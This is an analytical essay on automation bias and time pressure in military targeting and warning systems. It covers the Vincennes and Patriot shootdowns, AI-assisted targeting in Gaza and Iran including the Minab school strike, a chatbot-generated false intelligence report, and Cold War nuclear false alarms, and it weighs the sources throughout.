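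Calling this algorithm aversion is therefore misleading, because Aegis gave the crew no recommendation to reject. They believed one another's reports and did not check them against an instrument that would have shown the reported altitude was wrong. Their first mistake, over the Mode II signal, was closer to automation bias, because they accepted an electronic reading too readily.

### The frigate nearby

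USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles from Vincennes, tracked the same aircraft and heard it identified as an F-14. Her commander, David Carlson, judged that it was not a threat, partly because it was not on course to pass close to his ship and emitted no fighter radar signals. Some of his crew thought it was an airliner.

Sides was not fighting gunboats, so the comparison somewhat supports the idea that pressure contributed to the mistake on Vincennes. But the aircraft was flying towards Vincennes, not Sides, so the captains also had different evidence. According to Cox, Carlson did not pass on his judgment because he assumed that Aegis gave Vincennes a better picture than he had. If so, his trust in another ship's more advanced system removed a chance to correct the error.

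Rogers also created some of the pressure himself. Cox writes that Vincennes had pursued the gunboats into Iranian waters, contrary to standing orders, after they fired near the ship's helicopter. If Rogers had stayed farther away, he might have had the same few minutes to judge the aircraft, but probably without having to run a gun battle at the same time.

The investigators wrote only that stress "may have played a major role". They recommended that the Navy study its effects on the crews of ships like Vincennes, and Crist proposed adding measures of stress and overload to battle simulations. The Navy later ran a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress.

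### One minute to identify a Tornado

Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks aircraft and missiles and fires interceptors at them. Late on 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's screen had shown the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew queried the track, got no IFF reply and fired in self-defence. They had about one minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes the British inquiry.

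The inquiry found that Patriot's criteria for recognizing such missiles were too broad. The criteria covered the many types in use worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have, and a Tornado coming in to land met them. The Tornado's IFF had also failed, probably because the system lost power, and the cockpit gave no warning.

The crew tried to verify the classification with an IFF query and got no reply. This check was not independent of the classification, because Patriot had already used the lack of an IFF reply as one of its signs of a hostile missile.

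The crew could not get better evidence. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of friendly flights. The inquiry uses "autonomously" to describe this isolation, not to mean that the machine fired on its own. Because the crew had so little else to check, they hardly over-relied on Patriot.

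The Tornado might have survived if the Patriot crew had waited before firing. The inquiry thought the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But a crew that waits when the missile is real may be killed, so the value of waiting depends on how likely the alarm is to be correct.

That likelihood was low. In the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, the physicist Theodore Postol argued that there was never a reason to fire at an aeroplane, because Iraq's air force was grounded. The crew believed their target was an anti-radiation missile, but aircraft usually launch those, so his point applies to them as well.

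If Patriot encountered 10,000 friendly flights and one real anti-radiation missile, recognized the missile, and misread one friendly flight in 1,000 as a missile, it would raise ten false alarms and one true one. A crew that knew only that the symbol had appeared should then put the chance of a real missile at about 9%. A crew trained mainly to recognize threats has little reason to make this calculation.

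### The F/A-18 and the operating mode

On 2 April, two Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that in a third incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed the radar in response. It also reports that Patriots appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during the invasion.

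The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. According to SpaceNews, the board wrote in the public summary of its report that Patriot systems had too much autonomy and that operators should have played a greater role in choosing targets. The board also criticized the equipment used to identify friendly aircraft and the failure to combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* reports that the board wrote that the problem behind the incidents was "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

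Requiring a person's approval did not prevent some of Patriot's errors in 2003, so "too much autonomy" could mislead if it suggests that the machine chose its targets and fired while people watched. Patriot can work that way in its automatic mode, when it fires at any target that meets set criteria unless a person stops it. Army guidance from 2002 made this mode the default. In its semi-automatic mode, Patriot picks out threats, but a person has to order the engagement. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in the semi-automatic mode, and an operator confirmed an attack on a wrongly identified aircraft. The British summary likewise says that the crew launched the missile that hit the Tornado.

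### How the Army trained its crews

The British inquiry found that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats, with too little on the specific threats from Iraq or on recognizing false alarms. Crews may also have struggled with aircraft because, according to an Army briefing, officers had trained mainly to deal with ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the air had "atrophied" (quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003)).

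John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, makes crew training central to *Patriot Wars* (2017), his report on the system for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever mode it is in. An operator who cannot judge whether a classification is plausible has no basis for rejecting it, so her approval adds delay but little protection.

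If Hawley is right, an expert might use the one minute available to ask why an Iraqi anti-radiation missile would be approaching from that direction, while a crew that has practised only drills may spend it completing the drill. But training alone would not have supplied the data link that the Patriot crew lacked when it shot down the Tornado.

### Army and Navy doctrine

In their 2024 brief, Kahn and colleagues use the two systems to argue that organizations can build automation bias into their rules and training. Patriot and Aegis have similar modes, from manual identification to automatic firing. The Army made automatic engagement Patriot's default and drilled crews to trust it. The Navy assigned several sailors to identify each aircraft, even when Aegis could do so, and taught them that parts of the system could fail. They conclude that the Army relied more on the system and the Navy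 more on people, and that each approach carried its own risk.

The argument is plausible for Patriot, because the British inquiry reached much the same conclusion about training. The evidence is weaker for the Navy. The manual that Kahn and colleagues quote on the failings of IFF dates from 1991, three years after Vincennes shot down the airliner, so it is not evidence of what the ship's crew had learned. It may reflect lessons from the shootdown, since the investigators had asked the Navy to review how it trained IFF operators.

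The same manual requires crews to assume that an aircraft is an enemy if time is short and no correct IFF reply comes. The Patriot crew did something close to this with the Tornado. The two services may have treated automation differently when there was time, but under a tight deadline both treated the lack of a correct reply as a sign of hostility.

The services also faced different threats. A ballistic missile leaves so little time that automatic firing may be the only effective defence, and the Army relies on it for this reason, according to its guidance. The Navy had more time for human judgment against slower aircraft. Because the two systems had different missions, comparing them cannot show how much of the contrast came from doctrine and how much from the threats that shaped that doctrine.

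### Pressure as a cause

More time would probably have helped in both cases, but for different reasons. The Patriot crew would have seen the Tornado's flight path change. On Vincennes, the crucial check took only a glance, and the officer who could have made it had time to do so. He may have been too stressed or overloaded to think of it, or he might have trusted his colleagues even in calm conditions. The inquiry cannot establish which, because nobody observed the same officer handling similar reports outside battle.

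Investigators examined both incidents because they ended in disaster, so the cases don't show how often crews under similar pressure decide correctly. The nuclear duty officers who doubted their warning systems also had only minutes to decide. Rogers himself held fire at 20 miles, although he had announced that he would shoot at that distance.

According to the Vincennes inquiry, American ships in the region challenged aircraft 150 times in the month before the shootdown. Of these challenges, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners, and none led to a shootdown like that of Flight 655. Most of those crews were presumably not in a gun battle, which fits the idea that the fighting contributed to the mistake. But if the risk of such a mistake were one in 1,000 challenges in calm conditions and one in 100 during fighting, the most likely number of mistakes in 150 calm challenges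 would still be zero.

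## AI-assisted targeting and intelligence in Gaza and Iran

The Vincennes and Patriot crews had only minutes to decide because something seemed to be heading toward them. In a bombing campaign, the attacker largely sets the pace, so commanders decide how much time people get to check a target. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) calls a shortage of time "inherent" when the situation imposes it and "induced" when superiors press people to keep up with a machine.

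An officer who approves a target in 20 seconds may be deferring to the machine, which would be automation bias, or she may only be following an order to work at that speed. It is hard for outsiders to tell which, and nobody has published figures on how often officers in Gaza or Iran accepted right and wrong recommendations. Most of what is known about their checks comes from unnamed sources. Official statements describe the rules, and the experts who have testified by name were mostly not involved in the strikes.

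### Twenty seconds for each target

Gospel and Lavender are Israeli systems that propose targets in Gaza, with Gospel proposing buildings and other structures and Lavender marking people as suspected militants. The Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call described both systems in 2023 and 2024. For the Lavender report, the journalist Yuval Abraham spoke to six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who, according to Common Dreams, had personally used AI to generate targets.

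Longreads (2024) quotes the central passage of that report. Early in the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to check thoroughly why the system had chosen someone or to look at the raw intelligence. One source reported normally spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, just to make sure the person was male.

The 20-second figure comes from one unnamed officer's description of his or her own habit, though later accounts often present it as the army's general practice. The check could catch Lavender's mistake if it had marked a woman, but not if it had marked a male civilian, however carefully the officer looked.

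Unnamed sources also described pressure to produce targets. According to Amoroso and colleagues' summary of the +972 reports, automation raised the number of targets from 50 a year to 100 a day. One officer compared the work to a factory, saying there was no time to look deeply into a target and that superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated. The Conversation cites another Israeli intelligence officer, who told Middle East Eye that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all".

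The number of targets does not by itself explain such short checks. Suppose Lavender marked 30,000 people, which would fit +972's "tens of thousands". Fifty officers working ten hours a day could spend ten minutes on each person and finish in ten days. At 20 seconds per person, they would finish in under four hours. Ten minutes may be too little to establish whether someone is a militant, and the army may have had fewer officers to spare. But commanders decide how many officers to assign and how long to wait for them to finish.

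The Israeli military rejects this account. In an official reply quoted by The Conversation, it said analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the definitions in international law. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts at least partly compatible, since in both a person acts after the machine. They differ on what that person does. The military's statement describes a rule and the unnamed officers describe what happened in practice, so both could be accurate if officers did not follow the rule or if a 20-second look counted as an examination. Records of which files officers opened, like the logs in the prescribing experiment, would help settle the matter.

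### The level of confidence commanders accepted

*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, puts more weight on how sure the army needed to be before it bombed someone. It infers that the army probably had a threshold for deciding whether a strike was warranted. A high threshold would reduce the number of people killed through mistaken identity, while a low one could make the bombing effectively indiscriminate. RUSI argues that human involvement may matter most in setting this threshold.

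According to +972's sources, the army approved Lavender's lists knowing that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases, which suggests that commanders were willing to accept that error rate. Steven Feldstein, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told The Washington Post that the military also seemed to have lowered its standard for acceptable civilian casualties. That is a separate choice from accepting identification errors, because a strike on a correctly identified militant can still kill the people around him.

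An invented example shows how much the threshold can matter. Suppose that a system marks 1,000 people at a high threshold, 50 of them wrongly, and 4,000 at a low one, 800 of them wrongly. Suppose also that a 20-second check catches 4% of the errors and a thorough check catches 60%.

| Threshold | People marked | Marked wrongly | Errors left after a 20-second check | Errors left after a thorough check |
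|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,000 | 50 | 48 | 20 |
| Low | 4,000 | 800 | 768 | 320 |

With the low threshold, even thorough checks leave 320 errors, compared with 48 when officers barely check a list drawn up with the high threshold. Once commanders have chosen the low threshold and the 20-second check, automation bias can add few errors. An officer who trusted the system blindly would let through all 800 errors, compared with 768 for an officer with no bias.

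This is why the second account describes policy rather than automation bias. A commander who knows that about one name in ten is wrong and approves the list anyway has accepted some wrongful deaths in exchange for more targets or faster strikes. The system's output has not misled him. His decision may be worse than trusting a machine too much, but more training for the officers who check the names would not correct it.

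Amoroso and colleagues think that induced time pressure can also bias the people who check the system's advice. They suggest that junior officers copy their superiors' relaxed attitude to that advice. An officer may also expect personal blame if she wrongly overrides the system, whereas she can blame the AI if she accepts a bad recommendation. These inferences are plausible, but an officer who didn't particularly trust the system would respond to the same incentives. The West Point cadets, who rejected most wrong advice, were not judged by how many targets they approved.

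Giving the same officers ample time and no quota could separate the explanations. If they still approved names without looking further, that would be evidence of automation bias. RUSI thinks a mix of bias and pressure is likely, but the published reports don't show how much each contributed.

### A thousand targets in a day

Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the United States used AI more in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, than in any earlier conflict. Its main targeting platform was the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) explains that Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals, then classifies targets and recommends weapons. Maven also includes Claude, an AI model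 made by Anthropic, which ranks targets by importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes. The New York Times (2026) describes a narrower role in which Claude helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets.

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Reports differ on how many of these the software proposed. Military Times, citing the Washington Post, reports that it generated hundreds of strike coordinates that day, while The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets. If "hundreds" is right, some of the targets must have come from other sources.

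At this pace, commanders had about 86 seconds for each targeting decision, according to an article in War on the Rocks. The figure comes from dividing the 86,400 seconds in a day by the number of targets, and it assumes that one person made all the decisions, one after another, on the day of the strikes. It does not measure how long anyone took. Fifty people working in parallel would have had 72 minutes for each target, and commanders could have approved many targets before the war began. Still, a single person could not have reviewed the whole list properly on the first day.

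Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, confirmed that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" and said that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot, according to Arab News. He also said the tools cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. His statement does not specify how long people have to make the final decision or what evidence they see. Pledges to keep people in control of nuclear weapons leave out the same details.

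Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, raised this objection at a hearing of the US Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, which Military Times covered. She testified that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", and that the person who presses it often lacks the time, information or ability to challenge the recommendation. Her testimony was about AI-assisted warfare in general and was not based on observing American officers in Iran.

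### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Military Times reports at least 168 deaths, citing UN and Iranian officials, and more than 100 of the dead were under 12. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It had been inside the base until a wall was built between them sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images.

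A preliminary military investigation found that the United States was probably responsible and had probably used outdated targeting data. This account comes from officials and other anonymous sources who spoke to several news organizations, not from a published report. One official and another person familiar with the targeting confirmed to The Washington Post (2026) that the early findings pointed to an American strike. CNN's sources said Central Command, which ran the war, had drawn up the coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency information that did not show the school.

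The Decoder, summarizing a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool, but the note never reached commanders because the tool wasn't linked to the official target database. Staff later reviewed the building several times without updating the database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry.

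A former senior defence official, quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, said that specialists designate targets years in advance, with layers of oversight. A target may then go unreviewed until commanders consider a strike. The final review is therefore the most likely to catch a change, and it happens when time is shortest.

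Commanders may have skipped that last review. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (CNN, July 2026) that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on potential Iranian targets was severely out of date. Two unnamed sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, the warnings were part of the Pentagon's platform for developing targets.

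If the sources are right, haste contributed to the disaster by leading commanders to override a correct warning from a machine, rather than to defer to one. The closest parallel in the experiments is doctors dismissing prescribing alerts. How reasonable it was to ignore the warnings depends partly on how common they were. If the system had marked most Iranian targets as out of date, the warning would have done little to distinguish the school from other targets, but it would also have been a reason to delay many more strikes.

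### What remains unknown about AI's part

Officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they attributed to human failings common in war. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports much the same from former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign. Both accounts explain where the wrong information came from, but neither rules out that Maven put the school on a list of targets or moved it higher on one.

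According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site. The US government has not said whether AI played any part. In October 2026, David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed that a human had made the final decision. Even if he is right, that would not show whether the person checked anything.

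It is also unclear whether anyone vetted the target, according to The Decoder. American doctrine includes an optional process for checking the intelligence behind a strike. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

Suppose Maven did recommend the school using the old database entry. An officer who looked up the site in the same database would have found apparent confirmation, as the Patriot crew did when it queried the Tornado's broken transponder. To catch the error, she would have needed a source outside the database, such as a recent satellite image or the school's website. If she had one, she might still not have looked at it because Maven had already marked the site, which would be automation bias, or because her commander gave her no time, which would be ordered tempo.

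Planners working without AI would have had the same wrong entry, so they could have made the same mistake. AI might have made the mistake more likely by letting commanders attack more targets on the first day, with less time to re-check each one. This is an inference, and testing it would require knowing how many targets commanders would have struck and re-checked without AI.

The Pentagon has not released information that could settle these questions. An investigator from outside Central Command reportedly submitted findings in April 2026, but the command kept them for further examination. A US official told CNN that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. By early July, the Pentagon had not ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. Unnamed sources called this unprecedented. The official said the independent investigation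 was meant to replace the review. EconoTimes reported that the inquiry was still unpublished in late October.

At the Lantos Commission hearing, Feldstein questioned how far the Pentagon was verifying the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. Without that information, nobody can say how many errors there were besides the one at Minab, or whether targets that Maven proposed were wrong more often than others. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA suggested that the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties should state whether AI contributed to an incident, which the law does not specifically require.

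### Changes to Maven

Keating's *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Palantir responded to the strike by upgrading Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before it makes a recommendation. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command also tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence.

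The upgrade could help if the new check uses information that the old database lacked. Targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to examine. Such a comparison might have flagged the school in Minab. A check that searched only the linked databases would have missed the analyst's 2019 note, because the note was in a separate tool.

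A better warning also helps only if someone acts on it. If commanders did bypass the earlier warnings to save time, they could bypass new ones too. A rule that stopped a strike until someone had reviewed the old intelligence would address this, but it would slow the campaign. An automatic check could also make officers less careful if they assume Maven has already checked the intelligence, much as students with prescribing alerts spent less time reading the drug reference.

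### A false report about a Chinese ship

In September 2026, CNN reported that American forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship that spring because of a false intelligence report (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). The story relies on four unnamed sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* summarizes it in detail.

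An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to write this up as a standard intelligence report, then sent it out. CNN could not determine what the ship was actually carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product.

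Military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials examined the report more closely. They found that the analyst had used an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo, and the boarding did not go ahead. One source said the episode had "almost started a war". The sources do not explain what prompted the late check.

Keating calls the case an apparent textbook example of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, but the published accounts don't say what other evidence the analyst had or whether the analyst looked at it. The term fits less well for the officials who planned the boarding, who apparently did not know that a chatbot had produced the conclusion, so that can't be why they believed it. They trusted a familiar kind of document, as the officers on Vincennes trusted their colleagues' reports of a descending aircraft.

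The second use of AI may therefore have done as much damage as the first. Someone who receives a chatbot's answer can at least ask where it came from. The standard format removed the cue to ask and made an unchecked answer look like an analyst's finished work. Unnamed officials told CNN that the government has no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before using it in operations. A label on the report would have told readers what to check, though they would still have needed time to check it.

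Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers had always failed to question their sources. She thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident and harder to see where the information came from. If so, an analyst could make this mistake even without time pressure.

Nobody has reported that the analyst was short of time. Several veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI has increased the pressure to produce reports quickly, but they were speaking about the profession in general. The case shows how far an error can spread when someone fails to check a chatbot's answer, but it can't be used as an example of time pressure causing over-reliance.

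## False alarms in nuclear warning centres

Officers who watch for a nuclear attack have little time once a warning appears, because they must assess it before a missile could arrive. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, writes that people tend to over-trust machines, particularly in crises with little time, ambiguous information and extreme stress. Between 1979 and 1983, American and Soviet warning systems falsely reported attacks several times. The responses of the officers on duty are rare evidence from real nuclear command about whether people over-trust machines in such crises.

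### From a sensor to the president

The American system detected missiles in two steps, as Senators Hart and Goldwater explained in *Recent False Alerts From the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). Satellites picked up the heat of a missile's motor shortly after launch, and ground radars then tracked the missile. Each kind of sensor provided a check on the other, because a fault or natural event that caused a false reading in one was unlikely to cause one in the other.

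Four command posts shared the information. NORAD, a joint American and Canadian command inside a mountain in Colorado, analysed data from all the sensors and sent its results to the other three: the Pentagon's command centre, a backup centre in Maryland and the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers. The satellites and the newest radars for detecting submarine-launched missiles also sent their data directly to all four posts, so officers could compare NORAD's results with the sensor data.

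When the data were ambiguous, the duty officers conferred by telephone. If they could not rule out a threat, they held a "threat assessment conference", which brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A "missile attack conference" would have brought in the president, but by October 1980 nobody had called one.

The table gives rough Cold War timings, mostly from the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary. The radar figures are for systems built in the 1960s. The three-to-seven-minute figure for the president comes from a memoir by Robert Gates, a former White House official.

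| Stage | Land-based missiles | Submarine missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to impact | About 30 minutes | Less than 30 minutes |
| Warning from satellites | 25–30 minutes | Less than for land-based missiles |
| Warning from radar | About 15 minutes | 3–7 minutes |
| President's decision | 3–7 minutes | 3–7 minutes |

If duty officers took six minutes to assess a satellite report of land-based missiles and the president took seven to decide, 12 to 17 minutes would remain to reach him, brief him and send out orders. If the missiles were launched from submarines close to the coast, the assessment alone could take all the available time.

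Policy creates part of this time pressure. A missile's flight time is fixed, but a president has to decide within it only if he wants to launch before the enemy's warheads land. Successive administrations have kept that option, according to the National Security Archive (2019). Shanahan points out that in other situations leaders may have days or weeks to deliberate.

### A training scenario on live screens

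On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on the live warning screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon. NORAD's display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles. The officers there could not immediately tell that the attack was simulated, so they began the procedures for a real one. The defence secretary, Harold Brown, described the incident in a secret report to President Carter, which the White House aide William Odom forwarded with *NORAD False Alarm* (1979).

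Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed inconsistencies within 60 seconds, and NORAD's staff did at about the same time. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no missiles. A threat assessment conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes between the appearance of the data and NORAD's assessment. The two figures may measure different intervals.

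Meanwhile, ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would direct a nuclear war, without him on board. Accounts differ on whether nuclear forces were put on higher alert. Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) describes American bombers and missiles on full alert, and the Union of Concerned Scientists gives a similar account. But Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered any nuclear forces to a higher state of alert, and the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979) gave NATO allies the same assurance.

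Brown's version is more likely to be right. The telegram was meant to reassure, but Brown had less reason to mislead President Carter in a secret communication. Seven months later, he readily told Carter that bomber crews had started their engines during another false alarm.

Gates's memoir gives a more frightening account of this alarm. In it, Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser, at 3 a.m. to report that about 250 Soviet missiles had been launched, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

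Gates was repeating what Brzezinski had told him, and some of the details better fit the later alarm of 3 June 1980, when false warnings began at about 2:26 a.m. and the number of missiles on SAC's screen went from 200 to 2,020. Gates may have merged the two events. If the story is broadly true, Brzezinski came closer to accepting a false warning than any duty officer did, although he had asked for confirmation before acting. He was also at home, getting his information by telephone, while the duty officers could see that the sensors had detected nothing.

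### A faulty chip

NORAD checked its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending them messages in the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random. On 28 May, a screen at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, too briefly for anyone to react.

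The alarm of 3 June lasted about half an hour. This timeline combines the Senate report with *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980), which is Brown's account to Carter.

| Minutes after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows two submarine missiles, and soon 200 |
| Less than 2 | SAC orders bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
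| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine missiles, and soon afterwards 220 land-based missiles that have supposedly already landed |
| 32 | The Pentagon ends the threat assessment conference |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

According to Hart and Goldwater, all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not fit any pattern a real attack would produce, and the attack displayed differed from post to post. NORAD's own screen showed no missiles, because its data bypassed the faulty chip. Brown adds that the sensor readings were on the same boards as the computer's output, so the duty officers knew from the start that the alarm was probably false.

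Yet the bomber crews started their engines. SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert them at any sign of an attack, whether or not he believed it. Brown (1980) explains in *False Missile Alerts* that the Air Force no longer kept armed bombers in the air, so the crews needed every minute to get off the ground.

The Pacific command's airborne command post also took off. The Pentagon's duty officer had called the threat assessment conference to end the incident by making sure everyone knew there was no attack. But under standard procedures, calling the conference triggered the aircraft's launch.

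The officers therefore only partly refused to follow the machine, since they did not believe its warning but carried out the first steps it required. This was a reasonable way to handle a doubtful alarm. Starting a bomber's engines does little harm and can be reversed, while bombers still on the ground in a real attack would be destroyed. In the terms of signal detection theory, starting the engines and retaliating need different criteria, so very little evidence should be enough for the first and a great deal should be necessary before anyone considers the second.

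The arrangement is itself risky, because the other side might mistake the precautions for preparations to attack. After the June alarms, reporters asked the Pentagon whether this could start a chain reaction with Soviet duty officers. An unnamed official would not rule it out and hoped that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

On 6 June, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration as during the first alarm to find the fault, and the false missile warnings reappeared. A software change made after the first alarm did not catch them, and SAC's crews started their engines again. This time NORAD immediately reported that it had no confidence in the displays, and the officers did not escalate to a threat assessment conference, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

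According to a command history published by the National Security Archive, the Joint Chiefs then ordered commanders not to move forces in response to computer-generated warnings unless data directly from the sensors confirmed them. NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon also kept a secure telephone line open so that people could quickly overrule a false display (Brzezinski's 1980 note on the first alarm). The new order made checking the sensor data a condition of moving forces, unlike the "Verify" prompt in Skitka's experiment, which was ineffective.

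### When the sensor is wrong

In November and June, the sensor data did not match the warning screens. Officers faced a harder problem on 3 October 1979 because the false report came from a sensor. A West Coast radar indicated with "high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The radar had detected part of an old rocket falling out of orbit.

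Odom was on the conference call and described it to Brzezinski the same day. Odom (1979) wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that the Pentagon's duty officer should technically have moved to a higher-level conference, which would have brought in Brzezinski and Brown. The officer considered doing so but decided against it because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

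This is a better test of deference than the other alarms, because the officer held back despite a high-confidence report from a working sensor and a procedure that told him to escalate. The deadline helped him, since a missile that doesn't arrive on time probably doesn't exist. He could wait for that evidence partly because the predicted impact was in the ocean. Waiting would have been much more dangerous if the target had been a city.

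Odom found it "very chilling" to hear NORAD repeat that it had high confidence while he wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. He wrote that he could have put the president on the line instantly, but the data were too uncertain to support a decision. Bringing more senior people into the call would have added authority but no new evidence.

In March 1980, the Soviet Union launched several missiles from the area of the Kuril Islands, in the north-west Pacific, during a training exercise. The range of possible paths for one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. It took the officers five minutes to determine that the missiles were landing in the Soviet Far East (Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*). By then, SAC had already changed its bombers' readiness. Checking a second sensor could not have ruled out an attack, because it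 would have confirmed the launches. The officers had to keep tracking the missiles until they could tell where they were going.

### The Soviet alarm of 1983

In September 1983, the Soviet system reported a small salvo of American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, an officer in the warning centre, did not pass the alert on, according to Global Issues.

Petrov's decision shows that refusing to follow a false warning was not unique to American officers or procedures. Its value as evidence about deference depends on what other information he had. If Soviet radars had already had time to detect the missiles and showed nothing, he had a quick and reliable check, as the Americans did in November 1979. If he had to decide before radar could help, he relied much more on his own judgment. The small number of missiles also gave him a reason for doubt that the Americans lacked, since a country that starts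 a nuclear war with only a few missiles leaves most of its enemy's weapons intact.

Political calm is a poor explanation for his restraint. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) reports that a secret 1990 American review concluded that the United States might inadvertently have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger" in 1983.

### Why the officers doubted their screens

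Independent sensors are the best-supported explanation for how the American false alarms were recognised. The officers' reasons, as Brown, Odom and the senators recorded them, nearly always include a satellite or radar that had detected nothing. Satellite readings did not pass through NORAD's faulty chip, so they could be used to check its warnings. The Patriot crew did query the Tornado, but that check relied on the failed transponder that had already contributed to Patriot's mistake. Checking was also quick in the warning centres, and several teams were looking at the same data and talking to one another. On USS Vincennes, checking the altitude would have taken only a glance, but the officer who could have corrected it did not look.

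The June 1980 display showed an implausible attack, which helps to explain why officers rejected that alarm but not why they rejected the one in November 1979. In *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, Wright (2015) stresses how convincing the simulated attack in 1979 was. It showed missiles aimed at command centres, bombers and land-based missiles, as a real attempt to disarm the United States would. Since officers rejected both alarms within minutes, the fact that sensors detected no missiles probably mattered more than what the display showed.

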